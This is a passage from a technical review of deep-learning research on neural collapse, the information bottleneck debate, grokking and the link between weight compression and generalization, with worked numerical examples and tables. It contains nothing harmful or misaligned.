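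If weight decay and noise act together for long enough, a network can reach a steady state in which individual units keep changing but the overall pattern of activity does not. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer this way and tracked its main pattern of activity. The part of the pattern that distinguished the training inputs stayed aligned with their labels, while different units gradually came to carry it. Such a change would invalidate an explanation that gave each unit a fixed role, but not necessarily an automaton extracted from the distances between hidden states.

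Their theory also predicts how similar the hidden states of different inputs are, on average, in this steady state. For wide networks with the scaling they study, the similarities are those of a network with random hidden weights, plus a correction that groups inputs by label. The correction shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of units per layer, so even unlimited training would only slightly cluster the hidden states of a very wide network of this kind.

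## Tighter class clusters and the dispute over information compression

Weight decay and gradient noise can draw together the hidden states of inputs that share a label. This clustering is pronounced in image classifiers, where it is called neural collapse, and it continues long after training error reaches zero. Other researchers measured how much information hidden layers keep about their input, and their measurements turned out to track much the same clustering. This clustering is easy to confuse with the merging of automaton states, which follows a different rule.

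### Neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 image classifiers, covering three architectures and seven datasets, for 300 or 350 epochs each. In the last hidden layer and the output layer they saw four changes:

- The activations for each class converge on their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and point as far apart as possible. For C classes the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), which gives opposite directions for two classes, 120 degrees for three and about 96 degrees for ten.
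- The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision comes to match a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest mean.

The last change is attractive for interpretability because C stored vectors can then replace the output layer, but the layers that compute the activations stay as hard to read as before. Collapse is also a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that it starts before zero error and continues gradually afterwards. The training used SGD with weight decay, so remaining loss, noise and decay could all have contributed to the collapse.

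Let Σ_W be the covariance of the activations around their own class means, and Σ_B the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. Papyan and colleagues measure the spread within classes by plotting Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, C is the number of classes, and Σ_B† is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B. The pseudoinverse inverts Σ_B along directions in which the class means differ and is zero in all others. A simpler ratio, Tr Σ_W / Tr Σ_B, includes the spread in every direction.

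Here are both measures for four points in two classes, A and B.

| | Points in A | Points in B | Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C | Tr Σ_W / Tr Σ_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before collapse | (1, 1), (3, −1) | (−1, −1), (−3, 1) | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| After collapse | (1.9, 0.1), (2.1, −0.1) | (−1.9, −0.1), (−2.1, 0.1) | 0.00125 | 0.005 |
| Sideways spread only | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | 0 | 0.25 |

The class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0) in every row, so Tr Σ_B is 4. Before collapse, each point is 1 away from its class mean in both coordinates, so Tr Σ_W is 2. Shrinking these deviations tenfold cuts both measures a hundredfold. In the last row, the points of each class are still 2 apart, but only at right angles to the line between the class means, a direction the first measure excludes. With C classes, the means differ in at most C − 1 directions, so the first measure can be zero even if the points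 in each class have not collapsed to a single point.

Test accuracy rose between the first epoch with zero error and the last epoch for 18 of the 21 pairs of dataset and architecture. The median change was only about 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, the hardest dataset, one architecture's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.4%.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, doubt that collapse explains even the gains. They distinguish collapse on the training images from collapse on new ones. A standard network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, collapsed on the training images but not on the test images. Larger training sets made the test images cluster more tightly and the training images less tightly. Collapse on the training data also does not determine how a network behaves on other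 data, since one can construct a network that collapses perfectly on its training set and answers at random on everything else.

Hui and colleagues also found cases in which more collapse made the last-layer activations less useful for a new task. We would expect this if collapse removes differences within a class. For example, if a network maps every picture of a dog to the same point, its last-layer activations can't be used to tell breeds apart.

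### A second phase of training?

Mutual information is another way to measure how much a layer has discarded. I(X;T) is the number of bits by which knowing a layer's activations T reduces uncertainty about the input X, and I(T;Y) is the same quantity for the label Y. According to the information bottleneck principle, a good representation keeps I(T;Y) high and I(X;T) low, so it retains what predicts the label and little else.

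Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked both quantities in small tanh networks trained to assign one of two labels to each of 4,096 patterns of twelve binary digits. They divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and treated activations in the same bins as identical. Across 50 networks, the layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred epochs, then lost information about the input over the remaining thousands.

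Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this second phase to gradient noise. After about 350 epochs, the random fluctuations of the gradient were larger than its average, so the weights moved almost at random among settings with low error. They argued that this movement favours settings that keep little information about the input, and believed the resulting compression largely explained why deep networks do not overfit. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the second phase also removed information about the label.

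Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases and then replaced tanh with ReLU. The ReLU layers showed no compression, but the networks still generalized well. Tanh networks also compressed under full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at each step and has no sampling noise, so compression did not require gradient noise.

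They traced it to saturation combined with binning. Suppose the input to a single tanh unit is equally likely to be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, and is multiplied by a weight. The table uses 30 bins between −1 and 1 for the unit's output.

| Weight | Outputs | Bins occupied | Information after binning | Information without binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±0.005, ±0.015 | 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 1 | ±0.46, ±0.91 | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
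| 5 | ±0.987, ±0.9999994 | 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

As the weight grows, the binned information rises and then falls, as in the original experiment. The four outputs remain distinct throughout, so the unit loses no information. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so larger weights keep pushing its positive outputs into separate bins.

Saxe and colleagues also found that compression and generalization can each occur without the other. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data kept compressing while they overfitted, and linear networks generalized acceptably without any compression. In one linear network, 70 of the 100 inputs were irrelevant to the task. The hidden layer lost information about those 70 while the network was fitting the data, but its total information about the input still increased.

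### Why the true information cannot fall

A network without internal noise computes its activations exactly from the input. If the input is continuous and the activations vary continuously with it, they can carry unlimited detail in their later decimal places, and I(X;T) is infinite. If the input is one of finitely many equally likely patterns, I(X;T) is the logarithm of their number unless two patterns produce exactly the same activations. With a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, that happens only for exceptional weights, which training has essentially no chance of reaching. For a tanh network with 4,096 patterns, the true value is therefore 12 bits at every epoch. ReLU can discard information because it maps all negative values to zero.

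Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, confirmed that the measured curves approach this constant as the bins get smaller. With larger bins, the measurement reflects how many groups of activations remain distinguishable at that bin size. This is similar to counting hidden states after merging those within a set distance of each other, and the result depends on the bin size just as the state count depends on the merging distance.

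Adding noise before measuring has a similar effect, but it also makes the result depend on scale. Suppose a two-weight network has hidden value a·x and output b·a·x, where x follows a standard normal distribution. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the hidden value, the information is ½ log₂(1 + a²/0.01) bits. Weight decay moves the weights (a, b) from (4, ¼) to (1, 1), which cuts the information from 5.3 bits to 3.3. The network still computes the same function, and no two inputs share a hidden value before noise is added. Saxe and colleagues give a family of linear networks with the same property.

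To avoid arbitrary noise, Goldfeld and colleagues made noise part of the network, adding a little Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and use. The network therefore actually lost information when activations came close together. Moderate noise barely affected accuracy on handwritten digits, where the noisy network made 51 errors, compared with 50 for the network without noise.

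One of their examples has a single tanh unit and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 share a label, and 3 has the other. As the weight grew, the first three outputs reached the lower limit of tanh one after another, and the information dropped each time two groups became indistinguishable. The unit carries 2 bits when all four outputs are separate, 1.5 when two have merged, and 0.8 when three have merged. With much more noise, the first three outputs were never distinguishable, so the information only rose as the two classes moved apart.

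The same happened in a noisy version of the network from the original experiment. Information in one layer rose until epoch 28 and fell from about epoch 80, when the activations began to cluster. Saturation later pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube. This network reached 97% test accuracy. A second version, with a penalty that kept the rows of each weight matrix nearly perpendicular and close to unit length, hardly saturated and showed almost no compression. It reached 98%, and its test loss, unlike the first network's, did not rise late in training.

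A difference of one percentage point is too small to suggest that compression does harm, and the penalty may have helped for other reasons. But the comparison shows that a network can learn this task well without compression. Compression also doesn't require saturation. A linear version of the network formed clusters and lost information too, as did a tiny network with leaky ReLU units, whose outputs are unbounded in both directions. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) also reported compression after changing the estimator. The disagreement over ReLU networks was therefore partly about how to measure compression.

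### Within-class variance as the common factor

Sakamoto and Sato connect the two subjects through V, the variance of hidden states within a class over all possible inputs, not just the training examples. Before computing V, they divide the hidden states by the length of the longest one, so that uniform growth or shrinkage has no effect.

Their first bound concerns test error. For two classes whose means both lie a distance m on the correct side of the decision boundary, it is

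test error ≤ V/(V + m²).

At m = 0.5, reducing V from 0.25 to 0.01 lowers the ceiling from 50% to 3.8%. The second bound concerns redundant information, meaning what the hidden state reveals about the input beyond its label. With added noise of standard deviation σ, on the same rescaled measure,

redundant information ≤ V/(2σ²) nats,

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. For σ = 0.1, the same reduction in V lowers this ceiling from 18 bits to 0.7.

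V cannot be computed from training data alone, but Sakamoto and Sato prove that the gap between V and the variance among training examples shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples per class, with a factor that depends on the size of the weights. The guarantee may be too loose to use for small training sets or large weights, so it doesn't rule out the failures of collapse that Hui and colleagues observed on test images.

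The next theorem compares how long fitting and collapse take. Under its assumptions, the training loss falls below ε₁ within about (1/η)·log(1/ε₁) steps, where η is the learning rate. The variance among training examples falls below a threshold set by ε₂ after about (1/(ηλ))·log(1/ε₂) steps, where λ is the strength of weight decay. If the logarithms are similar, collapse takes about 100 times as long as fitting at λ = 0.01.

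Weight decay produces this collapse by balancing the last two layers. Let W_L hold the output weights and W_{L−1} the weights into the last hidden layer, which is linear in the theorem. Without weight decay, gradient descent with very small steps leaves the matrix W_LᵀW_L − W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ unchanged. Weight decay shrinks it towards zero. When it reaches zero, the hidden layer uses only directions that affect the output, so two inputs with the same output must have the same hidden state. Before that, hidden states within a class can differ along directions that the output layer ignores, even if the fit is perfect.

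The theorem assumes squared error, smooth activation functions and a first hidden layer with at least as many units as there are training examples. Sakamoto and Sato leave collapse without weight decay as an open question.

### The experiments

Their main experiment used a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits with AdamW and initial weights eight times the usual size. This setup falls outside the theorem's conditions, so it tests whether the pattern holds more generally. The network fitted its training set early and reached 88% test accuracy by step 100,000. Across five random seeds, the within-class variance fell when test accuracy rose, well after the network had fitted the training set, and both changes happened sooner with stronger weight decay. Redundant information also fell, and with the strongest weight decay it fell slightly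 later than the variance.

The information estimates are rough. To make estimation feasible, Sakamoto and Sato reduced both the images and the hidden states to four dimensions, and some estimates came out negative, although the true value cannot be. A second measure of statistical dependence, which does not need this reduction, followed the variance more closely.

In a convolutional network, by contrast, hidden states were already well clustered when the network first fitted its training set, and test accuracy rose along with training accuracy. The theorem allows this because it sets only a latest time for collapse. In a larger convolutional network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, redundant information kept falling after the network had fitted them.

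In a one-layer transformer trained on digits, the ratio Tr Σ_W / Tr Σ_B followed test accuracy, but the rescaled variance did not. The rescaling can explain such a difference. For the four points before collapse in the first table, the rescaled variance is 0.2. Adding 100 to the first coordinate of every point makes the longest vector much longer and cuts the rescaled variance to about 0.0002, although the classes overlap as much as before. A small rescaled variance is useful only if the class means are also far apart.

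### What the upper bounds leave open

An upper bound on redundant information can fall while the information itself stays the same. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the hidden state can never carry more than 12 bits, so a bound of 18 bits excludes nothing. The bound starts to matter only when V drops below about 0.17 at σ = 0.1, or below about 0.0017 at σ = 0.01. Until then, V could shrink a great deal with no change in the redundant information.

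Redundant information can also be low when the variance is high. Suppose the hidden states of a class sit at just two points, 1 apart and equally common. Then V is 0.25 and the ceiling at σ = 0.1 is again 18 bits, but the hidden state reveals only which of the two points it is at, which is 1 bit. Sakamoto and Sato derive a tighter bound that is exact when the noisy hidden states of each class follow a normal distribution. Two separate points are far from normal, and that bound still gives 2.4 bits within this class when the points lie along one direction:

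½ log₂(1 + 0.25/0.01) ≈ 2.4 bits.

Even this tighter ceiling is more than twice the true value of 1 bit.

### Class clusters are not automaton states

A sequence model often needs to represent one class at two separate points. Neural collapse groups inputs by the label they require now, while a minimal DFA also takes into account the labels they require after every possible continuation. The two groupings agree only if the minimal DFA has exactly one accepting and one rejecting state, as it does for parity. When dead states are counted, only the first of the seven Tomita languages meets this condition.

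In Tomita 6 (as many a's as b's, modulo 3), the strings a and b are both outside the language, so they have the same label. Appending an a to each gives aa, which is outside, and ba, which is inside. If a and b shared a hidden state, the network would have to give aa and ba the same answer. Collapse by label would therefore remove information the network needs to classify longer strings.

Measures of neural collapse can therefore be misleading for sequence models. A model of Tomita 6 could have just three hidden states, the fewest possible for this language, equally common and at the corners of a triangle: (1, 0) for the accepting state, and (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) for the two rejecting states. Yet Tr Σ_W / Tr Σ_B would be 0.8, worse than for the uncollapsed points in the first table. Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C would be 0, the value for complete collapse, because the rejecting states differ only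 in a direction perpendicular to the line between the class means.

A better test of implicit merging would use the states of the minimal DFA as the classes and measure the spread within each class during training. In a simple RNN, this spread could not reach zero on Tomita 6, because the architecture needs more than three hidden states for that language. The test could still show whether hidden states with the same future move closer together after the network stops making errors.

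Rajpal and Goodman (2026) use the word compression in yet another sense in *Invariance before structure*. They passed signals from chaotic systems through 500 recurrent tanh units with fixed random weights, and trained only a ten-unit layer that reads them and a readout that predicts the next input. They measure state-space compression as the information that the trained representation carries about its own next value, minus the information that the individual recurrent units carry about that value, with a correction for overlap between pairs of units.

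This measure fell until about epoch 10 and then rose for the rest of the 100 epochs. When Rajpal and Goodman scrambled the prediction targets, the measure fell but did not recover, so the later rise depended on learning how the signals change over time. A rise means that the representation predicts itself better than its parts do, whereas compression in the information bottleneck dispute means a fall in information about the input. The recurrent weights never changed, so the recurrent units' hidden states could not have merged during training.

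## Whether compression causes delayed generalization

In Sakamoto and Sato's experiment on handwritten digits, the hidden states of each class moved closer together as test accuracy rose. Other researchers have seen similar timing in grokking and concluded that a network generalizes because it becomes simpler. If so, compressing a memorizing network would make it generalize. But the network might find a general rule for some other reason, and then compress because the rule takes less information to store than memorized answers.

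### Addition on a circle

Power and colleagues introduced the term grokking in 2022 for a phenomenon in small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic. Researchers disagree about how widely grokking occurs elsewhere. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers have produced it on other kinds of data only by using much larger initial weights than usual, but Mehendale and Chopra cite a report of it in multi-step reasoning.

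In the standard task, the network reads two numbers from 0 to 96 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. There are 9,409 pairs, and the network trains on perhaps 30% of them. If it only memorizes those answers, it gets about 1% of the other pairs right, the same as guessing.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), whose work Mehendale and Chopra summarize, found that a network that has grokked the task treats numbers as angles. For some whole number w, called a frequency, it represents a by the cosine and sine of 2πwa/97. Identities such as

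cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

then give the angle for a + b. Each candidate answer c receives the score cos(2πw(a + b − c)/97), which is 1 if c is correct.

For 60 + 50, the correct answer is 13. With w = 1, 13 scores 1 and the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998. With w = 41, 13 still scores 1, but 14 scores −0.88. Adding the two scores gives 2 for 13 and only 0.11 for 14, so a few frequencies together are enough to pick out the right answer.

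Each frequency needs two directions in the network's activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, about four frequencies hold 90% of the embedding's strength, so the rule needs about eight directions. Memorized sums have no such pattern and take up many more directions. We would therefore expect compression and generalization to occur together, whichever causes the other.

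### The case that simplification comes first

*Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) argues that a network finds the memorizing solution first because it is easier to learn, and the generalizing solution later because it is more efficient. The paper measures efficiency by the linear mapping number, an estimate of how many linear functions one would need to imitate the network.

The linear mapping number is computed from pairs of inputs. For each pair, the input moves in a straight line from one to the other, and the squared correlation r² measures how straight the path of the outputs is. It is 1 for a straight path and 0 for a symmetric arch. The r² values for all pairs form a matrix. Its eigenvalues, taken as positive and divided by their sum, are treated as probabilities, and the linear mapping number is 2 to the power of their entropy in bits.

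With four inputs, if every r² is 1, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the linear mapping number is 1. If the inputs form two pairs, with r² equal to 1 within a pair and 0 between pairs, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the entropy is one bit and the linear mapping number is 2.

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31 and two other tasks. The linear mapping number fell steadily between memorization and generalization, almost in proportion to the test loss. This fits their claim, but the fall was clear only when they measured from the first hidden layer to the output. An untrained network also counts as simple by this measure, because it is nearly linear. On one task, comparing binary numbers digit by digit, the number rose again for a while after the network generalized.

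Nanda and colleagues divided grokking into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. They tracked these phases with two versions of the training loss. The restricted loss is calculated from only the part of the outputs at the rule's main frequencies, so it falls as the network builds the rule. The excluded loss is calculated without that part, so it rises during cleanup, when the network loses its memorized answers and can fit the training data only by using the rule.

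DeMoss and colleagues measured the description length of the weights, which is the number of bits needed to store them. Storing 1,000 weights rounded to four levels takes 2,000 bits if the pattern looks random and far fewer if rows repeat. Truong reports that this measure rose while the network memorized and fell when it generalized.

*Grokking* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a related measure on a 48-layer transformer and concluded that simplification drives generalization. Complexity dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when the network also began to generalize. But the main analysis used checkpoints at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, which are too far apart to show which change came first.

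The size of the weights gives the hypothesis some further support. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) tracked the weight norm in 14 runs with a clear delay. By the time a network generalized, its norm had fallen to a median of 42% of its value at memorization, and networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner. But the runs also differed in weight decay, which could have caused both the faster shrinking and the earlier generalization. A shrinking norm also isn't always necessary, since one of Mehendale and Chopra's networks generalized at about step 12,700 without weight decay, and its weights grew.

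### Counting directions by accuracy and by outputs

Mehendale and Chopra tried to separate cause from coincidence. They trained two kinds of network on addition modulo 97:

- A network with one hidden layer of 128 units, trained on 35% of the pairs with squared error and weak weight decay for 100,000 steps, from 15 random starts.
- A one-layer transformer, trained on 30% of the pairs with cross-entropy and strong weight decay for 25,000 steps, from 30 random starts, 29 of which led to generalization.

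Their main measure was effective rank, which is calculated from a matrix's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches its input along different directions. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values' shares of their total. For example, singular values of 4, 4, 1 and 1 have shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which give an effective rank of 3.3. Truong squares the singular values first, which would give 2.5, so effective ranks from the two papers are not directly comparable.

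Mehendale and Chopra also used the two counts of directions from the first section, one based on test accuracy and the other on the network's outputs. The accuracy-based count can fall even if the network still uses every direction. For example, if two directions contribute to the scores of a correct and a wrong answer, removing the weaker direction can change the scores but still leave the correct answer ahead, so accuracy stays the same.

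| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Scores with both directions (correct, wrong) | 0.80, 0.75 | 1.00, 0.45 |
| Contribution of the weaker direction | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.20 |
| Scores without it | 0.50, 0.55 | 0.70, 0.25 |
| Prediction without it | wrong | correct |
| Relative change in the scores | 33% | 33% |

Removing the weaker direction changes the scores by a third both early and later in training, so its contribution is unchanged. The number of directions needed to maintain accuracy falls from two to one only because the margin grows from 0.05 to 0.55.

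The same thing happened in the one-hidden-layer network, whose accuracy-based count fell to 65 while its output-based count stayed near 122. Its median margin grew more than fourfold between steps 12,500 and 20,000. By the output-based count, it needed about as many directions as networks trained on random labels.

The loss function explains why so many directions remained necessary. With squared error, the network had to output 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other 96. That pattern contains every possible frequency at equal strength, so leaving out even one changes the outputs by about 14%. Cross-entropy only requires the correct answer to score highest. When Mehendale and Chopra trained the same kind of network with cross-entropy, the output-based count eventually fell to between 70 and 81.

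In the transformer, 8 to 13 directions per matrix were enough by either criterion by the end of training. This held for the embedding, the output layer and the two matrices of the feedforward block (the part that processes each position separately). Keeping the strongest 13 or so directions of that block's input matrix preserved 99.8% of test accuracy, whereas random subspaces of the same size left about 12%. The transformer had therefore become simpler in a way that the growing margins can't explain.

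### What came first

All 29 transformers that grokked had memorized their training data almost immediately, but the step at which test accuracy first reached 95%, the onset, varied threefold. The timing of compression varied with the onset, with a correlation of 0.99. If memorization had triggered compression, compression should have come at about the same step in every run.

To see this, Mehendale and Chopra had to set aside an earlier fall in rank. Their weight decay multiplied every weight by 0.999 at each step, so by step 4,000 the random starting weights had shrunk to 2% of their size. This shrinkage alone lowered the effective rank of the feedforward input matrix to about 60% of its initial value, whether or not the network went on to generalize. A second, sharper fall came later, and the table shows its average timing relative to the onset.

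| Steps from onset | Event |
|---|---|
| −1,970 | restricted loss is halfway down, as the rule forms |
| −1,890 | effective rank begins its second fall |
| −1,030 | excluded loss is halfway up, as memorized answers disappear |
| −960 to −740 | output-based counts for three of the four matrices are halfway down |
| 0 | test accuracy reaches 95% |
| +905 | effective rank falls fastest |

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression follows grokking. Their table of events supports a weaker claim, because they mark the onset of grokking at 95% test accuracy, which comes late in the rise. Test accuracy averaged only 34% when effective rank began its second fall, and 37% of that fall took place before the onset. But in 28 of the 29 runs, the fall began only after test accuracy had reached 10%. Compression is therefore unlikely to have started the improvement in test accuracy, but it could have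 helped complete it.

Effective rank fell by about 60% between step 4,000 and the end of training in transformers that generalized, and by 15–23% in seven that memorized without generalizing. Six of those seven had weaker weight decay, which may partly explain the difference. The seventh had the same decay as the successful runs, and its rank fell by 15%. At step 5,000, 75 directions accounted for 99% of the squared singular values of its input matrix, close to the average of 73.5 in the successful runs. Rank before the transition therefore gave little indication of which networks would generalize.

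Truong reports that 87% of the fall in the embedding's effective rank came before generalization in a similar transformer, which looks like the opposite result. But Truong measured the fall from the start of training, which includes the decay of the random starting weights. Measured that way, the share in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers was 78%.

Truong then added layer normalization, which rescales activations inside the network, and changed nothing else. The share of compression completed before generalization dropped from 87% to 25%. The experiment used few random starts, but it suggests that a transformer can generalize before most of its compression happens. Truong suspected that compression came late because the network was insensitive to the scale of its inputs, but normalizing only the embedding did not reproduce the effect.

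Generalization and compression are more clearly separate in the one-hidden-layer network. The network reached 95% test accuracy at about step 12,600, when its effective rank was close to its maximum, and compression began about 6,400 steps later. The order was the same in all 45 runs, including 30 on two other tasks.

The optimizer caused that late compression. The gradients had become so small that ε, the constant AdamW adds to avoid dividing by zero, dominated its updates. AdamW then behaved like gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000. The largest singular value roughly doubled, while the weakest 63 directions stayed about the same size. Effective rank fell because a few directions grew, not because others disappeared. When Mehendale and Chopra continued training from step 20,000 with a larger ε, effective rank stayed near 118 instead of falling to 105, and test accuracy was 100%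 either way.

### Forcing a network to have low rank

If low rank causes generalization, imposing it from the start should shorten the delay. Mehendale and Chopra limited a matrix W to rank r by writing it as a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, and training A and B instead of W.

This changes how the network learns even when r is large enough to impose no limit. If G is the gradient with respect to W, ordinary gradient descent changes W by −ηG. Training the two factors changes their product by approximately

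−η(GBᵀB + AAᵀG),

which gives larger steps along directions where A and B are already large. Weight decay also favours low rank when it acts on two factors, as it did in Boursier and colleagues' matrix experiment. A fair comparison therefore needs a factorized control, in which W is also a product but r is at its maximum.

In the one-hidden-layer network, factorization sped up generalization, while the rank limit slowed it by a factor of about two and a half. The network generalized at step 12,483 in its ordinary form, at step 1,667 when factorized with no effective rank limit, and at step 4,133 when factorized with a rank limit of 32. Without the factorized control, low rank would appear to make generalization three times as fast.

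In the transformer, factorization alone slowed generalization. Each row below summarizes five runs, and the average onset includes only the runs that generalized within 25,000 steps.

| Factorized matrix | Rank limit | Runs that generalized | Average onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 5 | 10,500 |
| Feedforward input | 128 (control) | 5 | 14,100 |
| Feedforward input | 32 | 5 | 14,350 |
| Feedforward input | 24 | 4 | 16,312 |
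| Feedforward input | 16 | 3 | 16,417 |
| Feedforward input | 8 | 1 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | 128 (control) | 5 | 18,050 |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 | 15,750 |
| Embedding | 24 | 4 | 16,312 |
| Embedding | 16 | 0 | – |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 | – |

The finished rule needs about 13 directions of the input matrix and 8 of the embedding, so limits of 16 or more are high enough to allow it. None of those limits clearly helped, and most made generalization less reliable. The few averages below the controls are misleading because they exclude runs that failed to generalize. For example, the average of 12,500 for a limit of 8 comes from the only one of five networks that generalized.

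Five runs per setting are too few to rule out a modest benefit, since onsets within a setting often varied by several thousand steps. The results for the embedding are also erratic, with more successes at rank 24 than at rank 32. But a strong causal effect of low rank should have been visible, and a different intervention on the one-hidden-layer network didn't show one either. A penalty on the sum of the singular values cut the network's effective rank from 116 to 79 before the onset, and generalization came about 3,500 steps later than without the penalty.

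Perhaps a network needs spare directions to find the rule, even if the finished rule doesn't use them. An experiment in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) is consistent with this. Xu trained a transformer on modular addition and multiplication together and identified the main directions in which its weights moved. Xu then weakened the part of each gradient that lay outside those directions. Removing 1% of that part delayed generalization by 29%, and with 10% removed, the network did not generalize within 50,000 steps. With 50% removed, though, it did generalize, after a long delay. These results come from a single random start, so the exact thresholds may differ in other runs.

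### Generalizing without compressing

Rank caps test whether low rank is enough to make a network generalize sooner. The one-hidden-layer network generalized while its rank stayed high, so compression isn't necessary for generalization. The variants trained with cross-entropy are stronger evidence of this. Raising their weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 moved the start of generalization from step 10,100 to step 2,300, but the networks with the higher weight decay hardly compressed, reaching a final effective rank of 116 instead of 71.

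Truong found a similar case among networks whose weight norm was fixed throughout training. At one norm, the networks reached about 99% test accuracy but still had an effective rank of 42 after 200,000 steps. Networks at other norms typically ended near 7.5. The high-rank networks never reached 100%, so compression may have mattered for eliminating the last few errors.

Whether compression causes delayed generalization in the transformer is still an open question, because none of these experiments held its rank high to see whether it would generalize anyway. The most plausible causal role for compression is that cleanup removes memorized answers that interfere with the rule. The rank caps don't test this, because a network can memorize within the directions it is allowed, so imposing low rank from the start does not selectively remove those answers. A direct test would remove only the memorized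 part of the outputs once the rule had formed, then measure whether accuracy on new pairs rose immediately.

### Grokked networks that resist compression

If a grokked network uses only a few directions, it should still work when the rest are removed after training. Xu tested this on the transformer that had learned both addition and multiplication, keeping only the strongest 64 of the 128 directions in each weight matrix's change since the start of training. Accuracy fell from over 99% to about 1%. Setting the smaller half of the weight changes to zero had the same effect, even though the remaining half made up 99.3% of the total squared change.

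Xu concludes that the solution is spread over all directions of the weights. This may not conflict with Mehendale and Chopra's result, because they truncated the final weights and Xu truncated the change from the initial weights, which can give very different results. For example, suppose a diagonal matrix starts with the values 1 and 2 and ends with 5 and 0. Truncating the final matrix to its largest value loses nothing, since the other value is 0. The change is 4 and −2, so truncating it to its largest value and adding back the initial matrix gives 5 and 2 instead of 5 and 0.

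| | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 1 | 2 |
| Final weights | 5 | 0 |
| Change | 4 | −2 |
| Change, strongest direction only | 4 | 0 |
| Initial weights plus truncated change | 5 | 2 |

The final matrix uses only one direction, so truncating it to one direction would do no harm. But truncating the change brings back a random initial weight that training had removed. This probably affected Xu's test, because weight decay alone would have shrunk the initial weights to less than a thousandth of their size by the time the networks generalized. The change therefore contains almost the whole initial matrix with its sign reversed. Since a random matrix uses every direction, truncating the change cuts off part of this reversed copy and brings back part of the initial matrix.

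The networks' sensitivity to small errors is harder to explain. Making the total change in the weights 5% larger or smaller also reduced accuracy to chance, although this adds or subtracts only a twentieth of the initial weights. Xu's transformer had two layers, layer normalization and two tasks, so it may have been more fragile than Mehendale and Chopra's network. Truncating the final weights of Xu's transformer would show whether it was also less compressible.

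Xu rebuilt the network from its training history, using five to ten directions of movement computed from saved checkpoints. The rebuilt network was over 90% accurate on both tasks. The path of training was simple in that so few directions were enough, but each one specifies a change to all of the network's roughly 303,000 weights, so this does not give researchers a smaller network to interpret.

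### When test accuracy falls again

Very long training can also undo generalization. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a three-layer network on a subset of handwritten digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around a million steps and then collapsed, while training accuracy remained perfect. They call this anti-grokking and also observed it in a transformer trained on modular addition. The accuracy plotted for the digits after the collapse is about 50%, well above the 10% expected from guessing, although they describe the collapse as a return to chance.

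Prakash and Martin looked for signs of the collapse using only the weights. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which should make it look random, and found eigenvalues far too large for a random matrix. The number of these outliers grew as test accuracy fell. In the digit network, they traced some of the outliers to particular training examples that the network had memorized.

The eigenvalues of the unshuffled matrices also changed. The tail of their distribution falls off roughly as a power law, and a smaller exponent means that a few directions dominate more. In the digit network, the average exponent dropped from 2.9 around peak accuracy to 1.1 after the collapse. Prakash and Martin did not report effective rank, but a drop in the exponent would usually lower it. If so, the weights became more compressed as the network generalized worse. In the modular addition transformer,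 the exponent rose during the collapse, so this pattern does not hold for every network.

Weight decay made the decline smaller in the digit network. Test accuracy fell slightly from its peak and then levelled off, according to *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), which reports earlier experiments on the same effect. Without weight decay, the entropy of the weights' absolute values fell sharply during the collapse, and an estimate of the complexity of the network's local computations stayed low. By either measure, the network would have seemed simple while it was losing its ability to generalize.

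## Evidence from transformers and language models

Current language models are transformers, as were the small networks in some of the grokking experiments that came to use only a few directions. Whether longer training also makes a transformer's states merge is a separate question, because a transformer has no single hidden state that an automaton's state could match.

### Why a merger does not close a loop

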